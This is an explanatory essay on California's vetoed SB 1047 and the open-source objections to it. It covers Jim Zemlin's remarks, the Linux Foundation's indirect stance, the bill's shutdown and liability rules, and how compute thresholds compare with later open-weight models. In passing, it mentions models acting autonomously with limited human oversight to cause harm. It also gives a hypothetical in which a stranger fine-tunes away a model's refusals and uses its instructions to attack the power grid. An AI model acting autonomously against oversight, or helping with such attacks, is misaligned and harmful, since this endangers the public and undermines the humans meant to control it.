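# Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation and the Open-Source Objections to California's SB 1047

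## What was SB 1047, and which AI models would it have covered?

California's Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The Legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Some of the most persistent objections came from people who publish software and AI models for anyone to download and change. Jim Zemlin is executive director of one of their main institutions, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. How fair the objections were depends a good deal on which models the bill covered and on which version of it you read, since legislators amended the text at least nine times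 between March and August.

### Purpose and sponsors

Wiener aimed the bill at catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version that both houses passed, opens with findings that list biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the threats that future AI could help create. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs. In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's subject as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

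Wiener argued that California should act because nobody else would. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, described Congress as paralysed and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI as doubtful. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that promote it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which wanted the public computing cluster that the bill also proposed.

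### Open weights, open source and fine-tuning

The AI models at issue are essentially very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term, which properly means that the weights, the code and enough information about the training data are all free to use, study, modify and share. In the SB 1047 debate, people often used it loosely for any open-weight model.

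Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It costs far less than the original training and can change the model's behaviour a lot, including by removing the original developer's safeguards. When the weights are public, the original developer cannot monitor this.

The June version of the bill defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" as one that people could freely obtain, modify and redistribute. The enrolled text has neither that definition nor an exemption for open releases, so a company with a large enough model would have had the same duties whether it published the weights or kept them private.

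### How large was large enough?

Under the enrolled text, a model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, which engineers call a FLOP when the numbers have decimals. The total used in training is a rough measure of the scale of the training effort.

A model had to meet both conditions to be covered. The developer would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so if computing became cheap enough, a model trained with 10^26 operations would not have been covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have raised or lowered the operations threshold by regulation. The $100 million threshold would have been adjusted for inflation, but only the Legislature could have changed it otherwise.

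The bill would also have covered some fine-tuned models. Anyone who fine-tuned an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its "developer", with all of a developer's duties. The June text set only the computing threshold. Wiener added the dollar figure in August, and Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was meant to ensure that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations under the bill. Calvin worked for one of the sponsors, but the enrolled bill's definition of "developer" supports his account.

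Below that line, a fine-tuned copy was meant to count as a "covered model derivative", as did unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to consider derivatives when judging whether its model was safe. But the enrolled definition covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the cheap fine-tuning that nearly everyone does. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then $10 million buys about 10^25, and only runs between roughly 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would fit the definition. The June text had no dollar figure here, so this looks like a mistake in the later amendments. A court might well have departed from the literal wording, since the bill was to be liberally construed and developers had to test for the risks of later modifications in any case.

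The Assembly committee had a more basic worry about the 3 × 10^25 threshold. It doubted that the original developer could answer for a model's safety after other people had added nearly a third as much training again, as the threshold required. Leaked and perhaps unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer than GPT-4's reported total. The committee's remedy was to let the regulator revise the threshold from 2027, which mostly postponed the problem.

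The bill would have covered none of the open-weight models available in 2024. The largest was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, puts its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The database *Compute-intensive models* lists the same figure from Meta's own paper and includes a check, in which six operations for each of 405 billion parameters, times 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25. It lists the model as "open weights (restricted use)", so Llama was not open source in the strict sense. Most open models were far smaller. Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024), in *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, counted 84 large downloadable models with known training compute. Most had used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, a hundred to a thousand times below the bill's threshold.

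The most advanced models were closer to the bill's threshold than legislators were told. The Assembly committee wrote in June that these models used about a tenth of the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates, which it marks as low-precision, are about a fifth for GPT-4 and a half for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only 2.7 times the computing to pass the 10^26 threshold. The open-source objections were therefore about models that nobody had yet released but that were not far off. Open models have since stayed close to the best closed models, trailing them by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, though this gap is in capability, which the bill did not measure.

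### What a developer would have had to do

Nearly every duty referred back to the idea of a "critical harm". The enrolled text listed four kinds, each of which a covered model or a derivative had to have caused or "materially enabled":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for
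- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have violated it just because its model repeated a textbook.

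Before training a covered model, the bill would have required a developer to protect it against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and to be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for the risk of critical harms, how those tests dealt with later modifications such as fine-tuning, and when it would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed the protocol. The company had to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

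Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

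Other duties would have continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of release. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An incident could be the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

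Under the bill, the developer made the judgement itself and could release the model without a licence or other permission from the state, but the Attorney General could sue afterwards. The two main open-source complaints were about the shutdown requirement and how exposed a company would be to such lawsuits after giving its weights away.

Open-source developers argued less about the bill's other provisions. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and it would have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for a member of the open-source community, would have approved the agency's regulations. A public computing cluster called CalCompute would have served researchers and startups if the Legislature later funded it.

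### From introduction to veto

Wiener had sketched the idea in 2023 in a framework bill, SB 294, and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It moved easily through the Senate, which passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to the dated record at LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site. Much of what people wrote about the bill, then and later, describes provisions that did not survive to the final vote. The main differences are these:

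| | Spring version (Senate hearing, 2 April) | June version (Assembly hearing, 18 June) | Enrolled text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Exemption for models judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer | New Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
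| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

The spring version of the bill let a developer avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). Before training began, the company had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later form of this exemption a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It also said the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether, which was an overstatement, since a company that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it adopted the safeguards. But the Chamber was right that the exemption made little sense, and the Assembly privacy committee removed it in June.

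That committee's rewrite toughened the bill by applying its duties to every covered model and making audits compulsory, but it also softened the bill by narrowing the shutdown requirement in response to open-source developers.

The August changes more clearly favoured the bill's critics. Wiener's amendments, which the sponsors announced on 15 August, removed the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the bill would have created. Its main remaining tasks (updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) went to the Government Operations Agency. The amendments also removed the criminal penalty for perjury. A company officer would instead sign a "statement" of compliance and answer for a false one only under existing law. Developers would no longer have to specify their tests in detail before training, only record them before release. The amendments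 also replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

According to the official record, the Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. (Two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give 49–15 and 29–9.) The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and ignored how people would use them.

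## What did Jim Zemlin and the Linux Foundation say and do about the bill?

Zemlin seems not to have named SB 1047 in any speech, interview, post or letter from 2024, and the Linux Foundation seems not to have issued a statement on the bill in its own name. This is hard to prove, and he may have discussed the bill in private or signed a mass petition. He did make a few general remarks about AI regulation, some of them while the bill was moving through the Legislature, and the foundation belonged to the AI Alliance, a coalition that opposed the bill.

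### The foundation's stake in AI law

The Linux Foundation mostly supports software that other people write. Competing companies contribute engineers and money to shared projects, and the foundation provides the legal entity, staff and conferences. Besides Linux, it hosts Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and PyTorch, a toolkit developers use to train both open and closed AI models. Meta created PyTorch and transferred it to the foundation in 2022. Most of the foundation's money comes from companies, through membership dues, payments towards particular projects and event sponsorship. Its members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

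SB 1047 would not have regulated any of this work directly. The foundation does not spend $100 million on training a model, and the bill put no duties on people who write training software. Its stake was indirect. Some of its members might have trained covered models, and many of the programmers in its projects build on the open-weight models that such companies give away. (An organisation that lives on dues from rival companies also has some reason to keep out of fights over particular bills, which might explain its reticence, though that is a guess.)

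### Zemlin's remarks on regulation

Zemlin was already worried about closed models before Wiener introduced the bill. In a December 2023 keynote at a Linux Foundation conference in San Jose, he regretted "a little bit of a trend moving away from open AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was talking about companies' choices, not legislation.

He came closest to the subject of SB 1047 in Geneva on 29 May 2024, eight days after the California Senate passed it. He was on a panel about open and proprietary language models, held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The moderator asked the panellists what governance they would recommend, and mentioned the EU's AI Act. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024), Zemlin answered with a comparison from aviation. Air traffic control runs on open-source software, he said,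 but the burden of regulation falls on the airline industry. He wanted the same arrangement for AI: "The regulatory burden should be downstream", on those best equipped to handle it, and not on the open-source developers upstream. (The transcript is machine-made and at one point calls him "Jim Zimland", but the official report, ITU's *AI Governance Day*, confirms that he took part and summarises his opening remarks in much the same way.)

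This principle does not clearly count for or against SB 1047. Suppose Meta trains a model with PyTorch and publishes the weights, and a hospital fine-tunes a copy. Meta is downstream of PyTorch's programmers but upstream of the hospital, and the bill put its main duties on Meta. Zemlin probably thought of Meta as upstream, since he praised its Llama 3 model as open source in the same session. If so, his principle conflicts with the bill. But his test was who is best equipped, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is surely better equipped than a hospital to check whether that model could help someone build a weapon. The company is much less able to control what people do with the model after downloading it. Zemlin did not say how he would divide the burden between companies like Meta and those who adapt their models.

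He also warned against "closing down this $9 trillion shared asset". That figure comes from Harvard research on the value of open-source software in general. SB 1047 would not have applied to Linux or Kubernetes, so the figure doesn't measure what the bill might have cost.

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy policy, took a milder line than Zemlin on the same panel. She would not put the responsibility only on downstream users, because some things can be done only by the original developer and others only by the users. Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation sided with Zemlin. He was thinking of small groups of volunteers who could not afford $50,000 in lawyers' fees. Such groups were far below the bill's threshold for training a covered model.

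Zemlin differed from the bill more in his priorities than in his views on liability. He told the panel that people could "conjecture" about a theoretical artificial general intelligence, but that language models raised immediate problems. His examples were market consolidation, deepfakes and biased systems, and he thought open-source tools could help with all of them. Wiener's bill had nearly the reverse priorities, which suggests that Zemlin would not have ranked its subject first, though not that he wanted a veto.

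Zemlin also said that he could define open-source software clearly, but that nobody could give a good answer on what an open language model is. He said the foundation was working on a framework to describe openness at each level, from the chips to the data. The Assembly's June draft defined an open model in one line, which didn't mention training data or code.

In February, three months before Geneva, Zemlin discussed how open-source developers deal with governments. He was speaking on a panel that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 12 April as the podcast *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Zemlin said open-source communities are good at many things, but not at "explaining collectively to policy makers in simple terms". He suggested teaching policymakers about the layers of the technology so that they could see where it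 was open and where a few companies controlled too much of it. He also thought developers could build tools to head off some of regulators' more immediate concerns.

None of the panel highlights that a16z published mentions SB 1047, although the moderator, Anjney Midha of a16z, became one of the bill's vocal critics that summer. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, suggested on the same panel that regulation might aim "more downstream", so the idea was already circulating before Zemlin took it up in Geneva. Speaking there to a UN conference rather than the California Legislature, Zemlin more or less gave the lesson he had proposed. He went through the layers one at a time, from Nvidia's control of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run its chips, to the shortage of open data.

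### The AI Alliance's two statements

The Linux Foundation's only documented link to the campaign against SB 1047 is through the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI development. The alliance lists the foundation among its more than 50 founding members and collaborators.

The Alliance came out against the bill in May 2024. In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* reproduced the core of its argument. The Alliance accepted that Wiener was not targeting open source, but expected the bill to affect it dramatically. Developers would have to be able to shut down a covered model and everything derived from it, which they cannot do once other people have downloaded the weights. The Alliance wanted lawmakers to work out how a shutdown requirement could apply to open models before voting for it. It conceded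 that nobody had yet openly released a model that large, but open models were advancing quickly, and it thought the bill seemed "intended to freeze open source AI development at the 2024 level".

The Alliance was describing the spring version of the bill. The Assembly had narrowed the shutdown requirement before THE Journal quoted the statement.

The AI Alliance made its second statement when Newsom's veto was already a possibility. It wrote of its concerns from May that "those concerns remain". It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary systems, and that a veto would allow "a more balanced approach". This statement is much shorter and vaguer than the first. It does not mention the shutdown requirement, which had been the Alliance's most specific complaint, or any of the summer's amendments.

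How far do these statements commit the Linux Foundation? Not very far, I would have to say on the evidence of the signatures alone.

The second statement was issued on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance" but is signed only "The AI Alliance", and THE Journal credited the first to members without naming any. The alliance's list of members and collaborators also includes NASA, the National Science Foundation and CERN, and it is hard to believe that two US federal agencies and a European physics laboratory each approved a position on a California bill. The Linux Foundation does not appear to have distanced itself from the statements, however.

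The AI Alliance continued this argument in June 2025, when it opposed New York's RAISE Act, another bill on large AI models, partly because the bill would make developers liable "for downstream uses they cannot control". This objection is closer to what Zemlin said in Geneva than anything in the veto statement, but the wording is again the Alliance's.

### Letters and registered positions

Organisations had plenty of chances to oppose SB 1047 under their own names. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August asking for changes to protect the open-source community. The Linux Foundation would have been a suitable signatory, but only those three signed. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was also a founding member or collaborator of the AI Alliance, so belonging to the Alliance did not stop an organisation from speaking for itself.

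On 28 August a group of technology and business organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill. The announcement, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), names eight of them, including NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, but not the Linux Foundation.

For its hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 organisations that had registered opposition to SB 1047, and two more that would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Most were business associations, some with no obvious connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Neither the Linux Foundation nor any other open-source organisation was among them.

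This list shows only that the foundation had not formally opposed the bill by mid-June, not whether it had a view. The AI Alliance is also missing, although it had publicly opposed the bill a month earlier, and so is Meta. An organisation could also have registered later, for the hearings and votes of July and August.

The committee's analysis supports Zemlin's complaint from February. Its staff wrote that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community" and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby, to explain why. Open-source developers got an amendment from that hearing, but the Chamber had made their case for them.

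### Zemlin's position since the veto

Zemlin has since become more confident about open models. In August 2025 he gave the keynote at the Open Source Summit in Amsterdam. InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU* reports that he argued the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown open models could be "equally performant", and that he took OpenAI's release of its own open model, gpt-oss, as confirmation. His view that open models had caught up with proprietary ones was a slight exaggeration, since Epoch AI still measures a gap of some months. He also said that attention was moving from frontier models to agents, which carry out a series of tasks with less supervision. ITdaily's *Europe’s turn* led its report of the speech with his $9 trillion figure for open source.

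The foundation itself took a public position on open weights in July 2026, as one of 25 original signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, IBM, a16z, Mozilla and Hugging Face also signed. The foundation had not joined Mozilla and Hugging Face's letter to Wiener two years earlier. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, but that Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not.

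The signatories conceded that once a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer controls them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This had been central to the dispute over SB 1047, and in 2024 the AI Alliance had used it to argue that developers could not comply with the bill. It is also the best reason for testing a model carefully before release, since nobody can recall it afterwards. The signatories answered that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. This is a reasonable case for open models in cybersecurity, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, because finding a flaw in a model does not provide a vaccine.

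Three days later, the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) repeated these arguments and added a note to policymakers. The foundation accepted that AI needs rigorous testing, strong safeguards and human oversight, but asked governments to address "specific, demonstrated harms with targeted measures". SB 1047 would have required precautions before any such harm had occurred, so the foundation would probably oppose a similar bill today. It is harder to know whether it held the same view in 2024. Zemlin contributed only a short quotation to the post, in which he welcomed a new Nvidia-led alliance on AI security and did not mention legislation.

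## Could developers of open-weight models have met the shutdown and liability rules?

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. If SB 1047 had required Meta to be able to stop every copy of a future Llama, Meta could have complied only by not publishing it. The AI Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce were right about that. Whether the bill required this depends on the version, and by August the shutdown rule was easy to meet. The liability rules were harder to meet, mainly because a developer that publishes its weights has to do nearly all of its safety work before release.

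### The shutdown rule

Legislative staff made the shutdown rule sound alarming at first. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee told senators that developers would need a full shutdown capability, or "kill switch".

By 5 June the bill's definition of "full shutdown" covered "all copies and derivative models", but only on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the original developer or of someone who operated a computing cluster, meaning a very large data centre. The definition therefore excluded a copy on a hobbyist's computer. It might have included a copy that a startup ran on rented servers, which Meta has no way to shut down.

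The same text had an exclusion that Wiener seems to have meant for open releases. A full shutdown did not extend to a model that people obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and "not subject to separate negotiation". This is a roundabout description of a public licence, which gives everyone the same terms without their having to ask. The Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. Its complaint had some merit, because the exclusion mentioned covered models but not derivative models, so it was unclear whether it applied to a fine-tuned copy. The Chamber also described the exclusions as recent, so the text the AI Alliance objected to in May may not have included them.

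The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced all of this in June. Under its definition, a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the words "controlled by a developer" excluded downloaded copies, whether or not anyone had changed them. A cautious lawyer could still have worried that "a covered model", which had no such limit, included those copies. The enrolled text added the limit there too, changing the phrase to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

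The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself. It correctly assured open-source developers that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". The complaint about recalling downloaded copies was fair under the text before the June hearing, at least for copies on large clusters, but it had little basis after June and none after August.

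A company that published its weights would therefore have needed to be able to stop its own training runs and servers, which it presumably can do anyway. The bill would separately have required operators of computing clusters in data centres to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, even if they were only running one. That could have affected other people's copies of the weights, but very few users of open models rent that much computing power.

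The narrower shutdown rule did least about open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall, so the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk mattered much more. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but an open-weight developer has to judge the risk correctly before release.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

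The June text required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". But the assurance still concerned outcomes, and an open-weight developer has little control over those once other people have the weights.

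The August amendments required developers to take "reasonable care", which is a standard of conduct. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned defence of the amended bill, explained it as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. A developer could meet that standard even if its model caused harm.

The enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

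- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers could have hurt open-weight companies, since most of their frontier rivals keep their weights private and can monitor or ban users. The bill did not settle how to treat this difference, so a court might have accepted that an open developer cannot do these things or decided that giving up the ability was careless.

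Some other duties also fitted open models poorly. Developers had to take reasonable care that people could attribute a derivative's actions to that derivative, but anyone with the weights can try to remove identifying marks. The bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible", which would probably have excused most failures.

A less-noticed clause was more awkward because it voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users in exchange for access to the model. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, but a developer could not have relied on such a disclaimer against a claim under SB 1047. A developer also could not have used a licence to shift the burden to downstream users, where Zemlin wanted it to fall when he spoke in Geneva.

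### What the Attorney General could seek

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General and gave the victims of a disaster no new right to sue. For a first violation, the court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. For any later violation, the maximum was 30%. Earlier versions applied the same percentages to the model's total non-labour development cost, which would usually have been larger.

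These penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onwards that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine required a failure of reasonable care that led to a critical harm. This makes the bill sound slightly more lenient than it was, because the penalty clause did not require mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

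Even if a violation had done no harm and posed no imminent threat, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, perhaps to make a company carry out a missing audit or hold back a release. Earlier versions of the bill expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek deletion of a model and its weights. The enrolled text did not mention deletion, and an order to delete a published model would have achieved very little.

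The Attorney General could also seek uncapped damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which were a greater financial risk than the percentage-based penalties.

### Answering for what strangers do

The Chamber of Commerce complained that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control" and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Wiener's side replied that people could already sue a careless developer for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also claimed that the bill gave developers more clarity than ordinary negligence law.

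This reply is true but incomplete. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, and a court may find that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Courts had largely not tested how these rules apply to a company that publishes weights. SB 1047 would have settled part of the question against developers by writing into law a duty that extended to derivatives of their models, and it would have added a public enforcer and new penalties. An open-weight developer might well have preferred the existing uncertainty to the clarity the bill offered.

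The enrolled text did limit developers' responsibility by excluding harms that their creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. Read literally, the exclusion for information available elsewhere also covered any information people could get from open models too small for the bill to cover, so it would have broadened as small models improved.

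What about a model that becomes dangerous only after a stranger fine-tunes it? This was the case behind the Assembly committee's doubt about the fine-tuning threshold, and the mismatch looks even larger in operations than in the committee's count of tokens. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, as Epoch AI estimates, then the 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning in the committee's example would take about 3 × 10^17. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only at 3 × 10^25, some 90 million times more. (Before June, the line was a quarter of the computing that had gone into the original model.)

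This ratio makes the developer's position look worse than it was. A hundred examples can change a model's tone or train away its refusals, but they cannot teach it much new virology. When fine-tuning only unlocks an ability the model already has, the danger comes mostly from the original training, and the original developer is the right party to look for it. The developer can also afford to try this kind of fine-tuning before release.

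The harder case is a stranger who spends $5 million on specialist data and gives the model a new ability. No developer can test for every such modification in advance. The bill required a developer's protocol to describe how testing assessed later modifications, but it required only reasonable care in the testing, so the developer would not automatically have been at fault. After a catastrophe, it might still have had to persuade a court that it was not at fault.

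Some open-weight developers now do much of this testing without a law. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers evaluations of the company's first open-weight model for risks involving biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and tests by outside firms before release. Reflection also found that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But that rate applies to the model as published, and someone else may be able to train the refusals away. To satisfy SB 1047, a developer would have needed to know what its model could do without those refusals.

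### A hypothetical cyberattack

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights in March 2026. A stranger spends $20,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. The stranger then follows its precise instructions to attack California's electricity grid, and causes $600 million of damage. (This case is invented, and it applies the enrolled text as if Newsom had signed it.)

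The attack would have counted as a critical harm because the grid is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. An equally costly attack on a film studio would not have fit the cyberattack category, though the Attorney General might have tried to use the catch-all category for harms of comparable severity.

The company would not have broken the shutdown rule by failing to stop the stranger's copy. It would have needed a safety protocol before training, with tests that accounted for fine-tuning. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could materially enable such an attack, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it should not have published the weights. The stranger would have spent far too little to have a developer's duties under the bill, but would have committed crimes under other laws.

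To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the company violated one of its duties and that the violation caused the damage. Proving that the attacker used the company's model would not have been enough. The state would have had a weak case, despite the $600 million in damage, if the company had fine-tuned its own test copies, found that they gave an attacker little beyond what public tools offered, and documented this as carefully as its rivals did. The case would have been much stronger if the company had tested only the version with its refusals intact, provided that better tests would have revealed the danger.

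The company's lawyers could also have pointed to an apparent drafting mistake that left cheaply fine-tuned copies out of the definition of a derivative. The Attorney General could have replied that the original model materially enabled the attack and that the company chose to release it. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, because the bill counted harms that a covered model itself enabled.

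The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $15 million (10% of $150 million), only 2.5% of the damage. For a later violation, it would have been $45 million. But the state could also have sought damages, and if a court had awarded the full loss for a first violation, the company would have owed $615 million before any punitive damages or legal costs.

### Have open-weight models passed the threshold since 2024?

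The AI Alliance predicted that SB 1047 would freeze open AI at its 2024 level. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can observe its effects, but according to the available figures, nearly all open-weight developers have stayed well below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Date | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.9% |
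| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8% |
| Marin 535B | Training began by September 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| Beam | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |

The first four figures come from Epoch AI. The last two were calculated with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, using the numbers in Reflection's report and in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena described Marin as the largest training run ever conducted openly and live, but it would use less than a tenth of the compute Llama did.

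The newer models need so little computing largely because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. Beam has 501 billion parameters, but only 23 billion are active at a time, and the rule counts only the active ones.

The figure for Beam leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reflection ran this stage for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the stage may well have taken more computing than the first one. It used about 7 million chip-hours, so it alone would have reached the bill's other threshold, $100 million, only if each chip-hour cost about $14.

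Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is harder to classify because Moonshot does not seem to have published how much data it used. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. To reach 10^26 operations in its first stage of training, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Beam, so it probably did not reach that level.

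The most likely exception is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk promised in August 2025 to open-source it within about six months, and he repeated the commitment in February, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). xAI trained Grok 3 with around 200,000 chips, so its training might have exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for its successor, Grok 4, is five times that number. There is no clear sign that xAI has released Grok 3's weights, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, left it off a timeline of key open-weight releases he presented in October.

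Open models have meanwhile improved greatly without getting bigger by the bill's measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a single capability index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Open developers have therefore roughly kept pace with a frontier that has advanced a long way.

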